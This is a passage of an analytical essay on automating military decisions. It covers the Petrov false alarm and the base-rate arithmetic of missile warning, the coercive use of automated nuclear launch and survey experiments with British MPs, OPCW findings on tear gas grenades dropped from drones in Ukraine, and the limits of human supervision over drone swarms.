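The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to write a rule for, because the sensor itself was wrong. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused satellites to signal one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had no evidence that the warning was false, and ground radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away. But he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was still new. He reported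 a false alarm, although his instructions were to pass the warning to his superiors.

Programmers could now write Petrov's reasoning into software as a rule to disregard any attack of five missiles or fewer. That rule would have given the right answer in 1983. But it would also let an enemy who learned of it fire five missiles without triggering a response, perhaps enough to destroy the command system before the main attack. Petrov could use the reasoning once, in the situation he faced, without committing his country to it.

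Petrov may have done less to avert a war than legend has it. His superiors might also have dismissed the warning, or waited for the radars to confirm it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that a report from him could have led the leadership to order immediate retaliation. Still, the report would have reached Moscow when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and a computer program called VRYAN was adding to that fear. VRYAN estimated the risk of such a strike, and Soviet officials had given it mostly data that fitted what they already believed. Its bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

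People also make mistakes, and the Cold War record cannot show how often they would fail to catch a false alarm, because a single failure might have ended in nuclear war. Keeping a person in the system also doesn't help much if that person trusts it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Horowitz (2026) observes that this bias does little harm when a calculator is splitting a restaurant bill but could do a great deal when an algorithm is detecting missile launches.

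### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the years without one. Over 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99. The other 99,900 years would produce 999 false alarms. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, or about 9 percent. In symbols:

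P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

If a warning system gave about ten false alarms for every attack it detected, a country that launched automatically at every alarm would start about ten nuclear wars by mistake for each attack it answered. This ratio is invented, but as long as false alarms are much more common than attacks, most automatic launches would be mistakes.

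For redundancy, Lowther and McGiffin want their algorithms to check one another, as the United States already checks satellite detections against ground radar. If two systems with the same error rates had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, they would detect 98 of the 100 attacks over the same 100,000 years and give only about 10 false alarms. About 91 percent of alarms would then be real.

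But errors are often related. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms also set off the second, there would be about 100 joint false alarms, and a joint alarm would be real only half the time. A satellite and a radar work on different principles, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Algorithms that use the same satellite data are all exposed to any fault in it, even if they are designed differently. In 1983 they would all have received the same misleading data from sunlit clouds. The extra algorithms in the American proposal are therefore a much weaker check than the radar already in place.

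Alarms would be more reliable if the president switched on the automated system only in a crisis, when an attack is much more likely. If the chance of attack during a crisis were 1 in 20 and the error rates stayed the same, about 84 percent of alarms would be real. But about one in six would be false, and each false alarm would start a nuclear war in a crisis that might have ended peacefully. The error rates might also be higher in a crisis, since both sides would be moving forces, and those movements could trigger false alarms.

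Perimeter compares well with the American proposal here because a nuclear explosion on one's own territory, followed by the loss of contact with the capital, is far harder to mistake than a flash on a satellite image.

### How automation could make a threat believable

Schwartz and Horowitz are less concerned about automated retaliation than about a state using an automated launch system to coerce a rival in a crisis. They build on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on brinkmanship, in which rivals compete by taking risks. In a game of chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash, because the first no longer can.

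Nuclear threats between nuclear-armed states are usually hard to believe because carrying them out would be ruinous. If Russia fired on Britain, Britain could fire back, so a Russian leader who had threatened to fire would have strong reason to back out, and the British government would know it. Automation is meant to remove the chance to back out, because a computer does not weigh the cost of retaliation before it launches unless it is programmed to.

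A target does better to yield when the probability that the threat will be carried out, multiplied by the damage, exceeds what is at stake:

probability × damage > stake

Suppose Britain values defending Estonia at 10 and puts the damage from a Russian nuclear strike at 100. It should yield if it thinks resisting carries more than a 10 percent chance of a strike. When the Russian president makes the decision, the British government puts that chance at 5 percent, so the expected damage is 5 and Britain resists. If Russia hands the decision to a machine that Britain believes is 90 percent likely to launch, the expected damage rises to 90 and Britain yields. Carrying out the threat would be as irrational as before, but Britain now thinks a strike is more likely because nobody in Moscow can reconsider.

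The same machine is dangerous to its owner. If it had a 10 percent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, and Russia put the damage from Western retaliation at 100, switching it on would carry an expected loss of 10. That would be worthwhile only if Russia valued Estonia at more than 10. Both governments might also automate, each hoping the other would yield, and then neither could back down to avoid nuclear war.

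Schwartz and Horowitz are only partly right to suggest that fear of an accident could help the coercer because a frightened target may back down. The machine might misfire even after Britain yields, so this risk gives Britain a reason to yield only if yielding gets the machine switched off sooner.

There is little historical evidence to test any of this. Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. No state is known to have tried coercion with an automated launch system, however, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments.

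### The Estonia experiment

Three experiments took place between September 2023 and October 2024, the first with 800 members of the British public, the second with about 1,060 more, and the third with 117 members of parliament (MPs). All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans keep control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect the NATO action, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

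In the first survey, the public rated a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points more likely when it was automated, and an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The first survey included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Without that sentence, people in the second survey still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an account for general readers published in August, gives the increase in the public's belief in a launch as over 13 points, slightly above the first survey's 12.3.

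The MPs reacted differently. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, yet they hardly thought a launch more likely. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports how they answered when Putin issued only a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons:

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, humans in control | Nuclear threat, automated |
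|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Unwillingness to cross the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither the difference of about half a point in belief nor the small rise in fear of an accident was statistically significant. Making the threat explicit reduced MPs' willingness to cross the line about twice as much as automating it did. A government could therefore get most of the effect on British politicians by making an explicit threat, without building an automated system.

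The MPs' answers do not fit the coercion model well. In the model, automation works by raising the probability of a launch, but the MPs' estimate of that probability barely changed, and some of them backed down anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, and may have wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Such an excuse would fit the model in a different way, because it would make yielding less politically damaging and so reduce the stake. The survey results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

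Nine points among 117 MPs is about ten people, so the estimate is rough. Each MP also read both versions of the threat, which makes the comparison more precise but may have drawn attention to the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs cause little distortion. A larger limitation is that no survey can reproduce a cabinet meeting with Russian troops in Tallinn. Even under the automated threat, at least 42 percent of the public in the first survey supported crossing the line. The experiment is decent evidence that automation can sway some people, but much weaker evidence that it would make a government abandon an ally.

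### Bluffing and verification

The scenario told the respondents that the machine existed and was on, an assurance a real government would lack. In Schelling's story, the other driver also sees the steering wheel fly out of the window, but a rival state cannot watch software take control in the same way. A state could demonstrate that a computer can launch a missile, but this would not prove that nobody could stop it. Publishing the code would expose its weaknesses to the enemy, and the state could run different code the next day.

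Leaders also have good reason to bluff. A government that falsely claimed to have automated its launch system might get the coercive benefit without any risk of misfire. Its opponents would know this and discount the claim. They would also know that political leaders, including autocrats, rarely like to give up control over their most important decisions.

Yet a bluff can work without fully convincing anyone. In the example above, Britain yields when it puts the chance of a strike above 10 percent. It puts that chance at 90 percent if the machine is real and 5 percent if Putin still decides, so a 6 percent chance that the machine is real is enough to make it yield. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue, without giving figures, that a reasonable, non-zero probability could make a government think harder about backing down. The threshold is low because the example sets the damage at ten times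 the stake, and a government that valued its alliances more highly would need more convincing.

A leader's claim to have automated the launch decision could be more believable if he is losing a war and might gamble, or if he distrusts his generals and might prefer a machine. Announcing it publicly could also make it more believable, because he would be risking his reputation if someone exposed the lie. Spies or intercepted messages might settle the matter, but intelligence agencies would have to find out whether a person could still override the system, which could depend on a setting that few people in Moscow knew about.

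Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO governments to rehearse their response to an automated threat and to warn that they would impose costs, such as sanctions, on any state they caught building an automated launch system. They also favour a binding ban on automated launch. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. A ban would face the same obstacle as an automated threat, because a state would struggle to prove whether or not it had given a machine control of its missiles.

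## Chemical agents dropped from drones

Chemical weapons, unlike automated launch, are already subject to a binding ban. Enforcing it has been difficult in Ukraine, where the government says Russian troops have used grenades and other munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals thousands of times, often dropping them from drones.

### What the convention forbids

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including Russia and Ukraine. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* explains that they undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical, whether or not it is on a list of banned substances, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

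The convention defines riot control agents, such as CS, as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. They are not in the convention's schedules, which list the chemicals under the closest controls. However, *The use of Riot Control Agents* notes that members must declare which agents they hold for riot control. The convention allows police to use these agents but prohibits armies from using them as a method of warfare.

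Soldiers may legally shoot an enemy in battle, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bars them from using tear gas on him. One reason is that the gas can help to kill soldiers by driving them out of a trench into gunfire, whereas a crowd that flees it can go home. Troops under attack also can't easily tell an irritant from a lethal agent, and may respond as if it were lethal. And if the convention allowed mild gases in battle, any army caught using gas could claim that its own was mild.

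The United States has long wanted exceptions to the ban on tear gas in war. A 1975 executive order lets American forces use it defensively to save lives, for example when rescuing downed aircrew. The order's supporters argue that gas is less harmful than explosives when civilians are mixed in with fighters. That argument has some merit, but it doesn't apply to using gas to drive soldiers into the open to be shot.

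The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, whether a person or software picks the target. A drone pilot's judgment can decide whether an attack with a conventional grenade is lawful, because the pilot has to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the harm to bystanders. But dropping a tear gas grenade into an enemy trench would breach the convention even if the pilot had confirmed on live video that everyone there was a soldier and a commander had approved the attack.

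### What the OPCW confirmed

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention. In May 2024 it called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", The Kyiv Independent reported, and said that neither had formally asked it to investigate. Ukraine then requested technical assistance. OPCW teams interviewed witnesses, collected samples that Ukrainian investigators had taken at the front, and sent them to two laboratories, which worked separately.

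The OPCW (2024) found CS in samples from an incident near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW (2025) then confirmed CS in samples from three more incidents. A third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covered a drone that Ukrainian border guards had shot down.

| OPCW report | Incidents | Where the laboratories found CS or related chemicals | Evidence of a drone |
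|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | A grenade and the soil beside it | Five soldiers heard a drone, then an object hitting the ground |
| February 2025 | Mariivka, 2 October 2024; Illinka, 12 and 14 October 2024 | Four grenades, and soil and plants beside them | Soldiers reported drops from drones, and in at least two cases heard the "clap" of a release |
| June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, soil and plants, and traces on the drone's frame | Soldiers intercepted its camera feed, shot it down and found the wreck with two grenades |

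The physical effects were mild. The soldier who went to look at the Illinka grenade had watering eyes for about five minutes and a blocked nose for about twenty.

The June 2025 report has the best evidence that drones carried the gas. The traces on the drone's frame would prove little by themselves, because they could have come from two CS grenades near where it burned on the ground. The guard's account is more useful evidence than the traces. He said he watched the drone's own camera feed as it crossed the Dnieper towards his dugout, and that the feed then showed the grass where the drone fell.

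Ukrainian investigators had collected all the samples one to seven days after the incidents. The OPCW checked the custody records and the data embedded in photos and videos, and interviewed witnesses with only an interpreter present. Those checks make later tampering unlikely, but they don't establish who released the grenades, which the OPCW didn't try to find out. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes a note from the OPCW secretariat saying that the mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

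### What Ukraine concluded and Russia denies

Under a 2018 decision by the convention's members, a state investigating suspected chemical attacks on its own territory can ask the OPCW for experts to help identify the perpetrators. Ukrainian prosecutors say Ukraine was the first to do so. According to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*, the OPCW published the resulting report at Ukraine's request on 17 November 2026.

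The report concludes that Russian troops dropped a tear gas grenade from a Mavic 3, a camera drone on sale to the public, in the Illinka attack of September 2024, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). The investigation is the first to connect the weapons to the Russian military, Quell writes in the Associated Press report *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. Investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the drop. They also traced the grenade to a Russian state factory, which supplies such grenades to units at the front through a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

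The OPCW's secretariat judged that Ukraine had collected and preserved its evidence properly, but that judgment does not endorse Ukraine's conclusion. The supply chain is good evidence that the grenade was Russian, but weaker evidence that a Russian dropped it, because armies capture each other's ammunition. Witnesses told the OPCW that opposing troops were about 8 kilometres away across a dry river, which supports Ukraine's case. The video would largely settle the matter if it is genuine.

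Russia disputes the 79-page report. Vladimir Tarabrin, its envoy to the OPCW, said that the report rests on a "fabricated publication" from a fake Telegram channel that no longer exists, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted*. He also said that nobody could confirm or refute the material, which seems inconsistent with calling it a fabrication. The channel's disappearance makes the original post harder to check, but it doesn't affect the laboratory results or the grenade's markings.

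Russia also denies the wider accusations and makes its own. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Tarabrin says that Russia regularly records Ukrainian use of riot control agents, chloropicrin and other toxic chemicals, and that it asked the OPCW for technical help in July 2025. Ukraine denies using any riot control agents against Russian forces. TASS also reports the Russian mission's legal objection that technical assistance covers only an assessment of incidents involving chemicals and gives the OPCW no authority to investigate. Even if correct, this objection would not change the finding that the samples contained CS.

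Ukraine's total is much harder to assess. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 attacks with hazardous chemicals, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical attention. The OPCW's three reports cover five incidents around two villages, too few and too close together to show whether the total is accurate. Western intelligence agencies also believe that Russian forces use irritants to drive troops out of trenches, according to a July 2025 Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. This supports the claim that there is a pattern of use but doesn't confirm how many attacks there were.

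The OPCW has confirmed only CS, an irritant. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reports that the United States and Britain have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent more dangerous than CS. No OPCW laboratory result has confirmed that accusation. No comparable public evidence shows that anyone in this war has dropped a nerve agent from a drone.

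### Who flew the drones, and what autonomy would change

People probably piloted these drones. The one that crashed near Mariivka was a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by live video, and it was transmitting pictures when the guards intercepted it. A Mavic 3 normally has a remote pilot too. The OPCW reports don't identify any pilots, and a video link doesn't prove that a person chose the moment of release. But nothing made public suggests that software selected the targets.

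On 19 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that he planned attacks with CS grenades and ordered his men to carry them out, and that the men dropped at least seven grenades between September 2024 and January 2025, according to UNN's *A Russian colonel was notified of suspicion*. Channel 24's *В суд передано дело в отношении 9 оккупантов, применивших химическое оружие* (2026) reports that prosecutors had sent a separate indictment of nine Russian servicemen to court two months earlier, over at least 14 drone attacks that injured seven Ukrainian soldiers in the Kharkiv region. These are accusations, and Ukraine may never be able to bring the accused to court.

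Autonomous drones would make such cases harder to build. A drone that found its own way to a trench might send no video, leaving defenders nothing to intercept and investigators fewer clues to its origin. The grenade would still have its markings, and a wreck might hold software or flight data. Investigators could often trace the weapon to an army, but they would struggle to connect it to a particular soldier.

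Autonomy would add little to deniability. A government whose drone bombed a hospital could blame a software error. That excuse fails for tear gas, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use in war against any target and somebody had to load the grenade. Claiming that the enemy staged the attack would be more convincing, but Russia can already do that without autonomy, because anyone can buy a cheap drone.

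Autonomous drones would reduce the number of people who could refuse to take part in a chemical attack. Today each flight needs a willing pilot, but a commander might need only a few people to load and launch dozens of autonomous drones, and there would be fewer witnesses. It's doubtful that a pilot's conscience gives much protection, though. If even a tenth of the 14,000 cases Ukraine alleges are real, Russian soldiers have followed such orders well over a thousand times. They may have obeyed because tear gas seemed too mild to be worth a court martial, but Syria gives little reason to expect that more soldiers would refuse to use a lethal agent. OPCW investigators concluded that a crewed Syrian air force helicopter dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

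### From tear gas to retaliation

If other governments tolerate the use of irritants, armies might come to treat tear gas as an ordinary weapon, and commanders who already had the grenades, drones and trained crews might try deadlier chemicals. Iraq followed roughly this path in its war with Iran, using tear gas in 1982, mustard gas in 1983 and a nerve agent in 1984. The United States used large amounts of CS tear gas in Vietnam, partly to clear tunnels, but never went on to lethal gas there. Using tear gas makes escalation easier, but whether a government escalates depends on how desperate it is and what response it expects.

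The response to Russia has been limited. Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions, and the European Union has extended its chemical weapons sanctions regime until 2031. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's mechanisms to be used to identify the perpetrators. Most of the convention's 193 members did not join them, even if each EU member is counted separately. RUSI had warned two years earlier that the OPCW's credibility was at stake if its first report led to no further action.

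Ukraine (2026) places the grenades in a wider pattern with chemical attacks in Syria and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Five European governments believe Navalny was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine in Russian custody. If they are right, Russia still has access to lethal poisons and the will to use them. But a secret killing in a prison shows little about whether tear gas on the battlefield has made worse attacks more likely, and the Syrian attacks began long before the first OPCW finding in Ukraine.

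Mistaken identification could cause escalation even if nobody chose to use anything stronger than tear gas. Soldiers can't see what an approaching drone carries, and when gas appears they often don't learn what it was. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* reports that Ukraine recorded 323 gas attacks in October 2024 and had identified the gas in only 15 of them. The army was short of hundreds of the more capable detectors, which cost $100,000 to $600,000 each. If soldiers died in a gassed dugout from another cause, such as smoke or a blast, their commanders might report a nerve agent attack.

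Ukraine couldn't lawfully respond with chemical weapons, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them even in retaliation. It could bomb the suspected depots or ask its allies to act. President Joe Biden said in March 2022 that Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine would bring a response that depended on the nature of the use. If a tear gas grenade were misreported as a lethal chemical attack, nuclear-armed states could therefore move closer to war. That has not happened so far, despite years of alleged attacks, which suggests that governments wait for laboratory results before treating a gas attack as lethal. They might act sooner if many soldiers died in one night.

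### Why lethal agents may not follow

Militaries have found gas an unreliable way to kill large numbers of people, though popular accounts of chemical drones often assume otherwise. Small drones carry little, and wind and weather make the effects of gas in the open hard to predict. Trained troops have masks and can move away, as the guards at Illinka did on 12 October 2024. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but by a common estimate it killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 percent of the military dead.

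Lethal agents are also dangerous to the people who make, store and load them. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023, so a government that wanted such agents would have to make them secretly or already have a hidden stockpile. Ordinary explosives are cheaper, safer to handle and legal to use against soldiers, and they don't bring chemical weapons sanctions.

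Armies use tear gas for a different purpose, to force people out of cover that explosives can't easily reach. They then kill them in the open with conventional weapons, so a deadlier gas would add little. These limits protect soldiers better than civilians, who rarely have masks or training. They also wouldn't restrain a government that wanted to terrorise a town more than to win a battle.

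## How drone swarms are commanded and where supervision fails

The drones that dropped tear gas on Ukrainian trenches probably had a pilot each. Even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A swarm is meant to let one person direct many drones, which divide the tasks among themselves.

A large group of drones flying together is not necessarily a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded them all, and the drones made no decisions. In *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that it can be hard to tell such a display from a swarm without knowing the software.

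### Central, layered and distributed command

Drones have to exchange information to coordinate. Most do it by radio, but some watch each other. The Straits Times reports that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours. A red drone might go for the highest-priority target and an orange one for the next. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it takes over the red one's target. The method is crude, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same.

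Under central command, the operator gives an order to a single controller, usually one of the drones, which assigns tasks to the others. All information passes through the controller, so the operator can in principle see the whole swarm and change what a particular drone is doing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate this as more predictable than less centralized arrangements. However, an enemy who destroys the controller can cripple the swarm unless another drone takes its place.

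Under layered command, the operator sends orders to several lead drones, each of which directs a squad. The operator can redirect one squad without affecting the others, but learns about individual drones mainly through their leaders. Orders take longer to arrive as the swarm grows, so layered command suits small groups best.

A swarm under distributed command has no leader, so it can survive the loss of any single drone. The operator broadcasts a goal, and the drones divide the work by voting, bidding for tasks or reacting to their neighbours. The operator can change the goal, the area or the time limit, but can't easily change which drone attacks what. People also struggle to follow the exchanges through which such a swarm reaches a decision, as Verbruggen (2019) explains in *The Question of Swarms Control*, so they may not know how close the swarm is to deciding.

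Some distributed swarms carry a library of rehearsed behaviours, such as searching or tracking, and the operator switches between them. This makes the swarms more predictable, but they may have no suitable behaviour for situations the programmers did not foresee. Verbruggen adds that these behaviours reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's.

A swarm can also combine these command models. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, suggests using different models for different decisions. For example, drones could settle their spacing among themselves but refer every proposed attack to a person.

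Whatever the structure, the operator mostly supervises the group rather than each drone. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, it asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their paths in the air, so the planners had to think in terms of a box of airspace instead.

A box limits where the drones go, but the operator may still not know what they are doing inside it. Verbruggen's review of laboratory research found that operators often judge a swarm by how it looks, which can be a poor guide to how well it is performing. Orders can also backfire. Repeatedly telling a half-scattered swarm to regroup may scatter it further, so doing nothing is sometimes better.

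In 2019, Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away. That forecast proved wrong within two years, and better displays may since have solved some of the problems she describes. They would not solve the problem of testing, because engineers can show that each drone works as specified without knowing how the group will behave.

### How many drones one person can supervise

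Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can run at once, which they call fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If a drone can go 50 seconds without attention and takes 10 seconds to redirect, fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of six drones and gets back to the first just as its 50 seconds run out.

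In practice the number is usually lower. Each interaction takes longer as drones are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If an interaction takes 15 seconds instead of 10, the formula gives about four drones. A 2008 study cited in Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* also found that one operator could handle only four drones without a significant loss of effectiveness.

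Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots one operator can control. One reason is that neglect time, how long a robot is left unattended, depends partly on how long the operator thinks it can manage alone. An operator who distrusts the drones and checks each one after 20 seconds instead of 50 can run only three.

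Swarming largely removes this limit on flying the drones, because the operator directs the group and software controls the individual drones, but the limit on judging attacks remains. Neglect time measures how long a robot keeps making progress on its task unattended, so a drone flying efficiently towards the wrong building would seem to need no attention. Someone still has to check each building, and the drones may reach many of them at once.

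Suppose a swarm proposes thirty attacks in a minute and one operator must approve each of them. That leaves two seconds per attack, which is hardly enough time to study an image and look for civilians. If a proper check takes ten seconds, checking all thirty would take five minutes, and the last target might have moved by then. Commanders would be tempted to approve attacks in batches, or to let each one go ahead unless the operator objected. Even when each attack needs separate approval, an operator with automation bias might approve them all without a proper check.

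Five operators could spend ten seconds on each attack. Scharre also suggests dividing the work by function, with one person monitoring the drones' condition, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force. Patel and Pinciroli (2019) warn, however, that operators who share a group of robots can become disengaged and lose track of what the group is doing.

Staffing is a weak reason to skip these checks. Flying thirty drones separately could take as many as 180 people, at up to six per drone, so a swarm with five people approving its attacks would still need far fewer. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because swarms are most useful when their drones strike together, and the requests for approval then arrive together too. People could approve the targets beforehand, while the drones wait nearby, but this works much better for bunkers than for targets that move, such as vehicles or soldiers.

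### Independent errors and shared faults

Even a very accurate weapon will make mistakes if an army uses it often enough. Suppose swarms carry out 1,000 attacks in an operation, and each attack has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance of getting through all 1,000 attacks without an error is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one error is

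1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent.

This assumes that the errors are independent, meaning one drone's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance of ten or more errors in the operation is then about one in nine million. The assumption is roughly reasonable for 1,000 human pilots, who differ in training, eyesight and judgment, though a bad map or a false briefing could mislead them all.

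It is much less reasonable to assume that drones will make errors independently when they are in a swarm, because every robot in it runs the same algorithm, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain. If fresh snow causes one drone's software to mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, other drones in the swarm will probably make the same mistake.

Suppose instead that the software makes no errors in 99 operations out of 100, but that unusual conditions in the remaining one set off a fault, and a tenth of its attacks hit the wrong target. The average error rate is still 0.1 percent, but the pattern is very different:

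| For operations of 1,000 attacks | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Usual number of errors when there are any | One or two | About 100 |
| Chance that 50 trial operations reveal no errors | Practically zero | About 60% |

A military could therefore run 50 full-scale trials of the faulty software, see no errors, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was safe. Real trials would be smaller and probably held in familiar conditions, so the fault would be even easier to miss.

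Coordination can also spread a single error. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) reports that in a system tested by the Russian state corporation Rostec, the first drone to detect a target passes it to the others, which then strike simultaneously. If the first detection is wrong, up to ten drones could attack the wrong target. Sharing information could reduce errors if several drones had to identify the target separately before any attacked. But if they all used the same recognition software, their agreement would be little evidence that they were right, as with missile-warning algorithms that share one satellite feed.

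Being able to stop an attack matters more when errors have a common cause. If errors are independent, one wrong strike is no reason to expect another, and calling off the remaining attacks would prevent at most about one more error on average. If the drones share a fault, the first wrong strike is strong evidence that others will follow, and a quick order to stop could prevent most of them, provided someone notices the mistake in time and the order reaches the drones.

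### Jamming and the power to abort

A remote pilot needs a working link to the drone, and in Ukraine both armies jam radio signals heavily. This pushes them to automate their drones in stages. The first stage is software that keeps a drone flying when the signal fails. The second is software that homes in on a target the pilot has already picked, which many drones in Ukraine now have. If the jamming begins before the pilot has found a target, neither helps, and the army has to give up the attack or let software search for a target.

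Only the last of these steps lets a machine choose the target. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to take that step, but they have alternatives. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, which keeps the pilot in control but somewhat reduces their range and agility. An army can also limit autonomous attacks to fixed targets that people chose beforehand.

Jamming also favours distributed command. Verbruggen notes that distributed swarms need less constant communication with an operator and have no single point of failure, but are less predictable than centralised ones. An army that prepares for heavy jamming may therefore choose the kind of swarm that is hardest for its operators to direct.

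Jamming can disrupt drone swarms. Scharre says that drones which coordinate by watching each other can't have their communications jammed directly, but most swarms use radio. In *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn considers swarms vulnerable to countermeasures against the information they rely on. Jamming might also split a swarm without stopping it, leaving some drones in contact with the operator, some only with each other and some with no one.

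An operator who is on the loop can no longer stop attacks when the link fails, so the enemy can take the human out of the loop by jamming the link in self-defense. As with Poseidon, engineers must choose what the weapon does when no message comes. If the drones broke off, a jammer would defeat the attack, so commanders have good reason to let them carry on. Small drones' batteries usually limit the danger to an hour or less, compared with several days for Poseidon, but a swarm can attack everything in its area within an hour.

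Nemyx, swarming software made by the American company Auterion, reassigns a target if the drone attacking it is lost, The Straits Times reports. This is sensible when the enemy has shot the drone down. But if a partly working link delivered an order to abort to only some of a swarm's drones, the rest might treat the ones that withdrew as losses and take over their targets, unless the programmers had provided for this.

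Even with a good link, an order takes time to spread and the drones take time to respond. Some researchers Verbruggen cites think it might be difficult to abort a swarm's mission once the swarm has begun to act dangerously. An army could keep its veto by letting drones attack only while they have a live link to a person. Jamming would then sometimes save a legitimate target, and an army that is losing may not be willing to accept that.

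### What militaries have fielded

Several armies have used small swarms in combat, but public evidence about whether the drones coordinated is often weak, and evidence about what people decided is even weaker.

| Swarm | Combat use | True swarm? | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Perdix, 2016 | No, a test | Yes | The mission; the drones were unarmed |
| American Swarm Forge, 2026 | No, a demonstration | Yes, by the software maker's account | The targets |
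| Chinese programmes | None known | Probably, in tests | Unknown |
| Israeli drones in Gaza, 2021 | Yes | Probably, for searching | Apparently whether to strike, using other weapons |
| Russian V2U | Reported in Ukraine | In a basic form | Unclear; the drones follow an order of priority |
| Russian Supercam system, 2026 | No, a test | Yes, by Rostec's account | Unclear; one operator controls up to ten drones |
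| Russian Geran-2 groups, 2026 | Yes | Claimed but unproven | Unclear; Russia describes minimal involvement |
| Ukrainian Pasika system | Yes | In a limited form | The targets |
| Ukrainian groups using Swarmer software | Yes | Yes, usually three drones | The area, and probably the target |

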